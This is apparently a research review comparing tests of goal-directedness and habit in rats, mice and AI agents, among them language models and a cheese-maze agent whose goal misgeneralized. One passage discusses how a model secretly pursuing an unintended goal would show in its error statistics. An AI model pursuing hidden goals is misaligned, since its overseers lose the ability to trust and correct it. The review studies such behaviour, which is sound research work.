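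The control group was necessary because illness might make any rat press less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The experimenters also had to withhold the food, because if pressing had still produced it, the rats could have learned during the test that the lever now led to something nasty. Without the food, they had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant.

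According to the review *Investigating habits*, animals press a lever less for a devalued food if their training stopped soon after they had learned the task. After much more training, rats often go on pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this a habit and explain it by a link from a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, to the response. The food strengthened this link during training but isn't part of the link.

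Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, compared short and long training in mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, one group practised for two days and the other for seven. Before each test, the mice had unlimited access to one flavour for 45 minutes. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they usually earned, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally after either flavour. In another test, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the briefly trained mice and got fewer drinks.

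When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the overtrained mice became sensitive to the value of the drink again. This suggests that they had never lost this sensitivity and that the habit had been overriding it. If so, an animal can have both a goal and a habit behind the same action, and a test may only show which of them is in control.

The same animal can also pass the test early in training and fail it later. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 13 rats to press a lever five times for sugar water or food pellets. The lever came out at the start of each trial and went back in when the rat had finished. After one session, the rats pressed less after filling up on their usual reward than after filling up on something else. After six sessions,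 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

With only 13 rats, this is weak evidence that the difference had disappeared. Researchers usually classify an action as a habit when they fail to find an effect, but that failure can have other causes. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the procedure doesn't devalue the outcome enough.

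Longer training does not always produce a habit either. In a second experiment by Vandaele and colleagues, rats that worked for pellets still passed the test after 43 sessions, while those that worked for sugar water failed their first test, after five sessions. Other rats trained with sugar water passed if the lever stayed extended the whole time. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressed less for alcohol once they had drunk some, even after at least 100 training sessions. In Iguchi (2017), *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats passed after eight days of training, but separate groups failed after two days and after 16.

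The result can also depend on how the reward is devalued. The pellet-trained rats in the study by Vandaele and colleagues pressed less when they were full of pellets, but an aversion created by illness had no detectable effect on their pressing. A result therefore applies to a particular action, reward and stage of training, and a single test is not enough to classify the animal.

### Making an outcome worthless to a trained agent

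Devaluing an outcome is harder with a maze agent. Its weights are usually fixed after training, so there is no equivalent of making an animal ill. Further training could teach it to avoid cheese, but this might replace an old rule with a new one, and the result would reveal little about what the agent was doing before.

A language model is easier to test because a tester can describe a new situation to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* contains something close to a devaluation test. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a grid presented as text. It always fetched the key when it had to unlock a door, but when the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs.

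An agent with the rule "fetch any key" would have kept fetching the key, so the drop is evidence that the model took account of what the key was for. But the key still influenced its moves. Without the door, about 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest route to the goal, but 75% of the remaining moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress this association. The model may therefore have had both a goal and something like a habit, as the overtrained mice seem to have had.

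### Looking for plans inside the network

A habit doesn't require predicting what an action will lead to. If researchers find such predictions inside a network and show that they affect its actions, they have evidence that the network is doing more than following habits.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for predictions in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. Its designers had not given the agent a planning procedure or a model of how its moves would change the board, so its skill might have come from a large collection of heuristics.

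Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes that saw only the board, so the network contained information about the agent's future moves that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board.

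Drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network started with a direct route that turned out to be impossible and replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

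To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the activity in one of the network's three layers at a time, so that it represented a plan to avoid the short route and head next onto the long one. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size. The table gives the share of levels the agent solved by the long route.

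| | Altered plan | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own route, layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's own route, layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, layer 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Route of a box, layer 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Route of a box, layer 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan. But the interventions changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. They don't show what the agent would do if putting boxes on targets became worthless. It might plan a new route in every level and still push boxes onto targets out of habit. If a goal is an outcome that an agent tends to bring about in changed circumstances, this agent has one. A psychologist who also requires the agent to respond to changes in the outcome's value would need another test.

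The evidence of planning in GPT-OSS-20B is weaker. The grid-world study used probes to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The map was blurred, but it usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the grid.

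This figure needs a baseline, though, because even a random move may look sensible on the decoded map. In an open area, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probes missed some of the model's information about the grid.

The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. Just after the model had reasoned, the probe identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it identified the next move only 41.5% of the time but was better at predicting five or more moves in a row. Even then, it got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they intervened in all the layers at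 once. They therefore have much less evidence than Bush and colleagues that the decoded plans cause the behaviour.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure the second kind of failure separately:

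goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, so it needs several to get a good estimate. The researchers estimate the model's skill at measuring by asking it only to measure a single block. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 centimetres, and the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimetres, it has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

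Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Most models scored below the maximum, especially on information-gathering tasks. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop.

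A model that measures every block once and then starts stacking may be following a routine, or it may have another aim. Everitt and colleagues point out that their score covers only the goal stated in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the model to keep its output short or finish quickly. A high score is ambiguous too, because a fixed script that measured every block 20 times and stacked the two tallest could get full marks by using all the measuring ability it had.

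The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", and its results got worse. When they told it to "really go for it", its results improved. This resembles a devaluation test, and a fixed routine for stacking blocks shouldn't respond to such remarks. Still, the model could have learned from human writing that discouraged people do careless work. Its reaction would then come from another learned rule, not from an outcome losing its value.

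### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Researchers can also look at whether an agent makes the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving in ways that serve no goal at all. They give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another:

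error = bias² + variance

incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that has a random half chance of being right on every question averages 0.5. That is 0.5 below a perfect score, so its bias² is 0.25. Each individual score is also 0.5 from the average, so its variance is 0.25. The total error is 0.5, and half of it is variance, so the model's incoherence is 0.5. A model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half would get as many answers right, but its incoherence would be 0 because its answers have no variance. The table includes two further examples.

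| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time on every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always wrong on the same half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right 10% of the time on every question | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With this scoring, a model that has the same chance of success on every question has an incoherence equal to that chance. The last model in the table fails at random nine times out of ten, so its incoherence is only 0.1, which makes it look almost as if it were consistently pursuing something else. All wrong answers score 0, so its incoherence would be the same even if it gave a different wrong answer each time. Hägele and colleagues use pass/fail scores for coding tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they use the probability that the model gives to each option,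 which can distinguish one repeated mistake from many different ones.

The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models' errors tended to be less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with size.

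One critic called the main result obvious because models reason for longer on harder questions and also make more mistakes on them. But more mistakes needn't mean more incoherence. In the table, the model that is right 10% of the time makes the most mistakes but has an incoherence of only 0.1. Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into two halves by length of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were more incoherent in the longer half. Another critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the result might come from the questions and not from the models.

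Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are naturally dynamical systems, which move from one state to the next, and that they act as optimisers only after considerable training. Optimisers of a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. Critics replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training doesn't pick systems at random. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the comparison and said this was the point, since nearly every useful property takes work to train. But then we can't infer from the rarity of optimisers whether a model will learn to pursue goals reliably before it learns to pursue the right one.

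Hägele and colleagues tested this by training small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

Critics objected that the smaller networks were biased because they weren't good enough at the task, not because they had a wrong goal. Similarly, a model that has never learned to carry digits will get the same sums wrong every time, even if it has no goal of getting them wrong. Sohl-Dickstein replied by questioning the distinction between ability and propensity, saying that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and that a lack of ability can cause one. Sohl-Dickstein added that a model secretly pursuing another goal would show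 up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

That is a reasonable defence of the formula as a description of errors, but a tester still can't infer a wrong goal from bias. A model with another goal may fail consistently, but so may one that lacks an ability or follows a fixed rule. To separate these explanations, a tester could first check, as Everitt and colleagues do, whether the model can perform the failed step when that is its only task. If it can, the tester could then make the unwanted outcome worthless and see whether the model still produces it.

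## Statistical models that allow more than one goal

Researchers can compare these views by writing each one as a statistical model, fitting it to a record of the agent's behaviour, and testing how well it predicts behaviour that wasn't used in the fitting.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, on the assumption that the agent is roughly rational. In practice, "roughly rational" usually means the kind of rule that MacDermott and colleagues used for the mouse at the fork, in which better actions are more likely:

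P(action | state) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(state, any available action))

Here Q is the total reward, now and later, that the agent can expect after taking the action. As before, a higher β means the agent picks the best action more reliably. The method then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a single path across a 5-by-5 grid that reaches a goal and misses some puddles on the way. A reward of zero everywhere would make every path optimal, so it would make the recorded path no more likely than any other. A high reward for the goal makes the recorded path more likely, and adding a penalty for puddles makes it more likely still, because the penalty rules out other short paths. The best explanation under this method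 is therefore that the agent avoided the puddles on purpose, although with only one path this could easily be luck.

### Four models of one agent

Suppose each episode takes an agent through ten rooms. Each room is randomly blue or red and contains a gem and a coin. The agent can take only one of them, and over many episodes it takes the gem half the time. Its choice in one room doesn't affect the next, so Q is the reward for the current choice, and we can set β to 1.

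**A single reward with fixed weights.** The agent gives each feature of an outcome a weight that never changes:

reward = θ(gem) × gem + θ(coin) × coin − θ(step) × number of steps

"Gem" is 1 if the agent takes the gem and 0 otherwise, and likewise for "coin". If the two weights are equal and the objects are equally far away, the agent takes each with 50% probability. If each step subtracts 0.5 from an object's score and the coin is two steps nearer, the probability of taking the coin rises to 73%. So in this statistical form of the one-goal view, the agent's choices can vary from room to room although its weights stay the same.

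**A mixture with one goal per episode.** The agent starts each episode with one of several goals and keeps it until the end. If ρ(k) is the share of episodes with goal k, then:

P(episode) = Σ over goals k of ρ(k) × P(choice 1 | k) × … × P(choice 10 | k)

For example, the agent might value the gem 2.2 more than the coin in half of its episodes, which makes it take the gem in 90% of those episodes. In the other half, it might value the coin 2.2 more and take the gem 10% of the time.

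**A switching model.** The agent has one goal at a time but can change it during an episode. The observer doesn't see the goal, and the chance of each new goal depends only on the current one:

P(goal in this room = j | goal in the last room = i) = Λ(i, j)

If the agent has a 0.9 probability of keeping its goal from one room to the next, each goal lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rooms on average.

**A context-conditional model.** The weights depend on something the observer can see, such as the colour c of the room:

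reward = θ(gem, c) × gem + θ(coin, c) × coin

The agent might value the gem 2.2 more in blue rooms and the coin 2.2 more in red ones. This is the closest of the four to shard theory.

All these agents take the gem half the time overall, so counting how often they take it can't distinguish them. They differ in how their choices are correlated across rooms. The table gives the chance that the agent makes the same choice in two rooms, with the objects always equally far away.

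| Model | Neighbouring rooms | First and tenth rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 50% | 50% |
| One goal per episode | 82% | 82% |
| Switching | 76% | 54% |
| Context-conditional, rooms of the same colour | 82% | 82% |
| Context-conditional, rooms of different colours | 18% | 18% |

Whether the models can be told apart depends partly on what the observer records. If all ten rooms in an episode had the same colour and nobody wrote it down, the context-conditional agent would produce the same kind of record as the mixture. A goal that seems to change at random may depend on something the researchers didn't measure.

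Some recent models combine hidden goals with observed context. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a small neural network to weight each goal at every step, based on what has happened so far in the episode. They tested it on a simulated agent that could give up on its destination. The chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points each time the agent hit a barrier, up to 90%. An ordinary switching model can't represent this because it has no memory of earlier barriers. The new model predicted the agent's behaviour best, but the ordinary one came close, so a model can predict behaviour quite well even if it is wrong about why the agent switches goals.

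### How to fit a mixture

To fit a mixture, a researcher has to estimate the goals and work out which episodes belong to each, but each task depends on the result of the other. The usual solution, expectation-maximisation (EM), is to start with a guess and alternate between the two tasks.

Suppose the agent took nine, eight, two and one gems in four episodes. We guess that it has two equally common goals, and that it takes the gem 60% of the time under goal A and 40% under goal B.

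1. Work out how probable it is that each episode came from goal A. By Bayes' rule, the answers are 96%, 92%, 8% and 4%.
2. Re-estimate each goal from all four episodes, counting each episode in proportion to these probabilities. The share of gems rises to 81% for goal A and falls to 19% for goal B.
3. Repeat both steps with the new estimates. The shares become 85% and 15% and then hardly change.

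The starting guess matters because, if both goals had started at 50%, every episode would have been equally probable under each, and the two goals would have stayed identical. For an agent in a maze, the second step takes more work because it requires solving a separate inverse reinforcement learning problem for each goal.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested a model that allows several goals on 12 paths through a grid with puddles. Five paths came from an expert that avoided the puddles and seven from one that ignored them. They allowed for five goals, and the algorithm returned two distinct policies and three copies. When a path fitted both experts, the algorithm divided it between them. The result included both real goals, but counting the clusters would have given five goals instead of two.

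In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim do not fix the number of goals in advance. Before accounting for how well each goal explains an episode, their model gives each existing goal a probability proportional to the number of episodes already assigned to it, and a new goal a probability proportional to a constant, α. In a driving simulation with three kinds of driver, the method found an average of 3.1 or 3.3 goals, depending on what the researchers assumed about likely rewards. EM found an average of 2.2 when allowed three goals and 3.1 when allowed six. The researcher can still influence the number, because a larger α makes new goals more likely.

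*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) describes a later method that again sets the number of reward functions high, but then merges any that lead to similar behaviour.

### Lapses that turned out to be strategies

Mice sometimes make mistakes on very easy tasks, and these lapses can make up 10% to 20% of trials in rodent experiments. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, found that lapses come in long runs. Psychologists had traditionally treated them as random, as if the animal tossed a biased coin on each trial to decide whether to pay attention.

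Researchers studied 37 mice that saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to show which side it was on. A correct answer earned water. They fitted a switching model in which each hidden state has its own weights for the pattern, a preference for one side, the previous choice and the previous correct answer. Three states were enough to describe most mice. In the "engaged" state, a mouse relied mainly on the pattern. In the other two, it favoured the left or the right and relied much less on the pattern.

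The engaged state lasted a median of 24 trials, and the left-biased and right-biased states lasted 13 and 12. If lapses were independent and made up 20% of trials, a run of them would last only 1.25 trials on average. Most 90-trial sessions (83%) included at least one switch between states. One mouse was right 80% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when it was engaged and about 60% when it wasn't.

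On trials not used for fitting, the three-state model was 4.2% more accurate than a model with one strategy, which predicted 78% of choices correctly, and 2.8% more accurate than the coin-tossing model. These small gains add up over many trials. For the mouse just mentioned, the three-state model improved on the coin-tossing model by 0.09 bits per trial, which made the record of 900 trials about 2 × 10²⁴ times as probable.

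To check whether the three states were an artefact of dividing up a gradual change, Ashwood and colleagues fitted a model with the same inputs but with weights that drifted smoothly from trial to trial. The three-state model predicted better for every mouse. A follow-up, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches*, let observed events influence the switches and found that some of the switching depended on context. Mice tended to use a left-biased strategy when the pattern appeared mostly on the left, and a right-biased one when it appeared mostly on the right.

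These results show that an organised pattern can look like noise when a model allows only one strategy. The mice may still have had a single goal, since a mouse that favours the left may want water just as much as an engaged one.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) came closer to this question in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* by fitting a separate reward function to each hidden state. They used records of mice moving through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. For water-deprived mice, they chose two states. The mice headed for the water in one and returned to the entrance in the other. The first state was more common early on and the second later, as one would expect once the mice had drunk enough.

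But Shah's objection to utility functions applies here too, because a function that can give a separate reward to every action in every situation can fit almost any policy. Zhu and colleagues also studied mice that chose between two water spouts, and defined the situation as the mouse's last three choices and their results. One of the three "intentions" they found was to pick whichever spout the mouse hadn't just chosen. This could be a goal of exploring or, equally, a rule to alternate.

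In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), simulated pedestrians pick one destination per episode, based on what they want and which places they believe are open. Doering and colleagues write that if real behaviour doesn't come from beliefs and desires in this way, the things their model tries to infer are not well defined.

### How many rankings explain a set of choices?

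Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, without randomness or hidden states. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) suppose we know what someone would choose from every possible set of options. They then look for the smallest number of rankings needed for every choice to be the best available option on at least one ranking.

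Their first example is a customer who chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking can put chicken above steak on one menu and below it on the other, but the choices fit two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The change is also sensible, because a kitchen that serves frog's legs may be good enough to cook a steak well.

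With enough rankings, though, we can explain any choices. If there are N options, we can write N rankings, each with a different option at the top, so that one of them puts whatever the person chooses first. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 rankings are always enough. To build them, we write one ranking for each option other than the one chosen from the full set, putting that other option first and the chosen one second.

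Suppose our agent chooses among a gem, a coin and a ring. It can pick any of three items from the full set and either of two from each of the three pairs, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible patterns of choice. Only six of these patterns fit a single ranking, but each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. We therefore learn nothing about the agent by finding that two rankings explain its choices.

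The smallest number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. Two rankings are therefore very unlikely to explain someone's choices among 30 options by accident.

Even then, the smallest number of rankings may not describe how the person chooses. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy follows one simple rule, but explaining the guest's choices among N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, or four for 16 slices. Kalai and colleagues call their own approach crude because counting rankings ignores how easy it is to say when each one applies. That ease is part of why the restaurant example is convincing.

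A similar preference for few changes appears in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with rewards that vary over time. Many such reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and one of the paper's algorithms picks the function that switches least often.

### Choosing the number of goals

Adding a goal to a mixture or switching model almost never makes it fit the data worse, so researchers need some way to decide when to stop. One is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest. An extra goal that only captures accidents in the first part won't help with the second. Another is to penalise complexity, for instance with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where the model with the lowest score wins:

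BIC = (number of estimated quantities) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × ln(probability of the data)

In the gem and coin example, a third goal would add two quantities to the mixture: how often the agent takes the gem under that goal and how many episodes the goal accounts for. With 1,000 choices, the third goal is worth adding only if it raises the log-probability of the data by more than ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

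Suppose the third goal improves the log-probability by 0.005 per choice. With 1,000 choices, the gain is 5, which is too small to justify adding the goal under BIC. With 10,000 choices, the gain is 50, which exceeds the BIC threshold of 9.2, so the goal is added. The agent is the same in both cases, but the researcher has enough data in the second to detect a smaller effect.

Predictions of held-out data can also keep improving as more goals are added. Sheng and colleagues tried models with one to six goals on two datasets, the thirsty mice in the labyrinth and robot-arm movements. The table shows how well each model predicted the held-out data, where higher (less negative) scores are better.

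| Number of goals | Mice | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Six goals predicted best in both cases, but Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice because each added goal improved prediction less, and because they could recognise the three as seeking water, going home and exploring. Zhu and colleagues had used BIC and chosen two goals for the thirsty mice in the same experiment. The two groups prepared the data differently and made different assumptions about switching between goals, so neither number is necessarily wrong, but both depend on the method.

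For the robot arms, Sheng and colleagues chose four goals, because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. They called the four approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. People were operating these arms by remote control, and someone moving a cup to a shelf goes through most of these phases with only that one aim. The four categories reflect real structure in the movements, but whether we call them four goals or four stages in pursuing one goal depends on how finely we describe the behaviour.

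A classifier can identify goals almost perfectly without showing how many the underlying system has. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule prompted a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters that each had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. Classifiers trained on labelled examples identified a character's motivation from its actions with 98% to 100% accuracy. But the researchers had set the number of motivations in their prompts, and a single network produced all the behaviour.

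Data that weren't used to fit a model can help show whether its states are more than a convenient summary. Ashwood and colleagues fitted their model only to what the mice saw and chose, yet response times also differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links mice's performance states to their arousal and to movements that the task didn't require. These findings support a real difference between being engaged and not, but they don't settle how many states there are. When Ashwood and colleagues allowed a fourth state, prediction improved slightly, and the model tended to split the engaged state into two that differed a little in their bias towards one side.

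## Evidence from maze agents: is there one consistent ranking of goals?

If an agent has one ranking of goals, a tester can work it out from some of its choices and use it to predict others. An agent that chooses crosses over rings and rings over diamonds should also choose crosses over diamonds, even in untested mazes. Two groups have looked for this consistency in maze agents, and their results seem to conflict. One studied an agent whose choice between two destinations depended on the layout of the maze. The other found that a single score for each object predicted most of its agents' choices.

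### The cheese maze

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, the only source of reward. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the agent later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random spots inside a square region at the top right, and these agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

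*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the agent trained with a 5-by-5 region. Alex Turner, who had helped propose shard theory, supervised the work. The mazes were up to 25 by 25 squares, and the agent saw the whole maze from above at every step. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere. The agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the top right in others. In a few it did neither, and in one maze it settled well below the top-right region.

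Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes this agent. The first is wrong because the agent sometimes ignores the cheese. The second would not have earned full reward in training, because an agent that went to the corner and stopped would have missed the cheese whenever it lay elsewhere in the region. The trained agent reached the cheese in nearly every episode. It could still have a single utility function that depends on where the cheese is. For example, "get the cheese if it is near the corner, and otherwise go to the corner" would have earned full reward, so the evidence does not support the conclusion some people draw that the agent must have learned several goals.

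### When the agent goes for the cheese

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split at what the researchers call the decision square. They tried to predict the agent's choice from distances in the maze, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability.

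The team first fitted the regression to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. It correctly predicted whether the agent would get the cheese in 83.3% of the test mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. Mini and colleagues later repeated the analysis on 5,239 mazes, leaving out those with the cheese in the training region. Using three distances, the regression was 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for the same baseline. A negative coefficient in the table means a longer distance made the agent less likely to get the cheese.

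| Distance | First analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the route | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to top-right region, straight line | +1.326 | left out |

The researchers could not explain the positive coefficient. They had expected a negative one, because a decision square far from the training region is less like the places where the agent had earned reward for reaching cheese. Distances in a maze tend to rise and fall together, so a regression can give one distance a coefficient with a misleading sign to compensate for another. Used alone, the distance from the decision square to the training region predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and the researchers came to regard its coefficient as a statistical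 artefact.

The distance from the cheese to the corner best predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese. In one maze the agent made a four-square detour for cheese fairly near the corner, but in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese near the start. The researchers fitted the same regression to 12 other agents, whose training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. The coefficient on this distance was negative for all 12, meaning that each was less likely to go to the cheese when it was farther from the corner.

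The length of the route also had a negative coefficient for all 13 agents. When the researchers edited mazes to lengthen the route while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Straying later on the route can't explain that change, though it could contribute to the negative coefficients. The agent chooses its moves with some randomness, so a longer route gives it more chances to stray. If it had a 95% chance of taking each step correctly, it would complete a five-step route 77% of the time and a 20-step route only 36% of the time.

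### Does it matter how close the cheese looks?

Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Shard theory suggested that cheese would trigger cheese-seeking more strongly when it looked close, even if the mouse had to walk just as far to get it.

An agent that only wants cheese and prefers to get it sooner should ignore its straight-line distance from the cheese. If each step of delay reduces the cheese's value by 1%, cheese that would be worth 10 immediately is worth 10 × 0.99¹², or about 8.9, when it is 12 steps away. That value is the same whether the steps lead straight across the maze or around a wall to the next square. Adding a second goal with a fixed value, such as reaching the corner, doesn't change this, because the delay in reaching the corner also depends only on the number of steps.

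The evidence for the effect is weak, however. Straight-line distance and route length are correlated at 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Dropping straight-line distance from the later regression reduced its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and made no difference in another batch of 10,000 runs. Among the 13 agents, its coefficient was clearly negative for seven, zero or almost zero for five and positive for one. Mini and colleagues suspect that the effect is real but are less confident of it than of the effect of route length.

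The stronger effects might fit a single utility function. The researchers suggested one in which the agent gains value at every step from being close to the corner, gains a fixed amount from the cheese, prefers to get value sooner, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would avoid cheese far from the corner because fetching it would take more time away from the corner. The researchers doubted that this function would predict the agent's choices well but said that it deserved a fair test. The dependence on layout therefore counts against a fixed preference for cheese over the corner, but it doesn't yet count against all explanations based on a single utility function.

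### Changing the network's activity

Mini and colleagues also altered the network while it was running. With the mouse at the start, they recorded 32,768 internal values about halfway through the network, first with cheese in the maze and then without. They called the difference between the two recordings the cheese vector. When they subtracted it from these values at every step, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

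The researchers found signs that this mainly hides the cheese from the agent rather than removing a desire for it. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. In several mazes, the altered agent behaved just as the normal agent does when there is no cheese. An agent with one utility function for both cheese and corner would also head for the corner if it couldn't see the cheese, so this experiment can't distinguish a single utility function from two separate motivations.

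The researchers made a second vector by comparing mazes with and without a path to the extreme top right. Adding it increased the agent's attraction to that corner, but subtracting it did not reduce the attraction. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both changes in behaviour appeared, which suggests that the network handles the two influences at least partly separately.

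Eleven channels in the agent's network, each a 16-by-16 grid of values, tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their values with those from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the other maze had cheese in the same place. Setting a single value in one channel to +5.5 often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well far from the route to the top right.

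The separation is less clear near the end of the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer signal a direction, such as up or left. These directions lead to the cheese when it is inside the training region, but often point towards the top right when it is outside. Because the same channels can guide the agent to either destination, disabling them would not remove one motivation and leave the other intact.

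### A ranking from the value estimate

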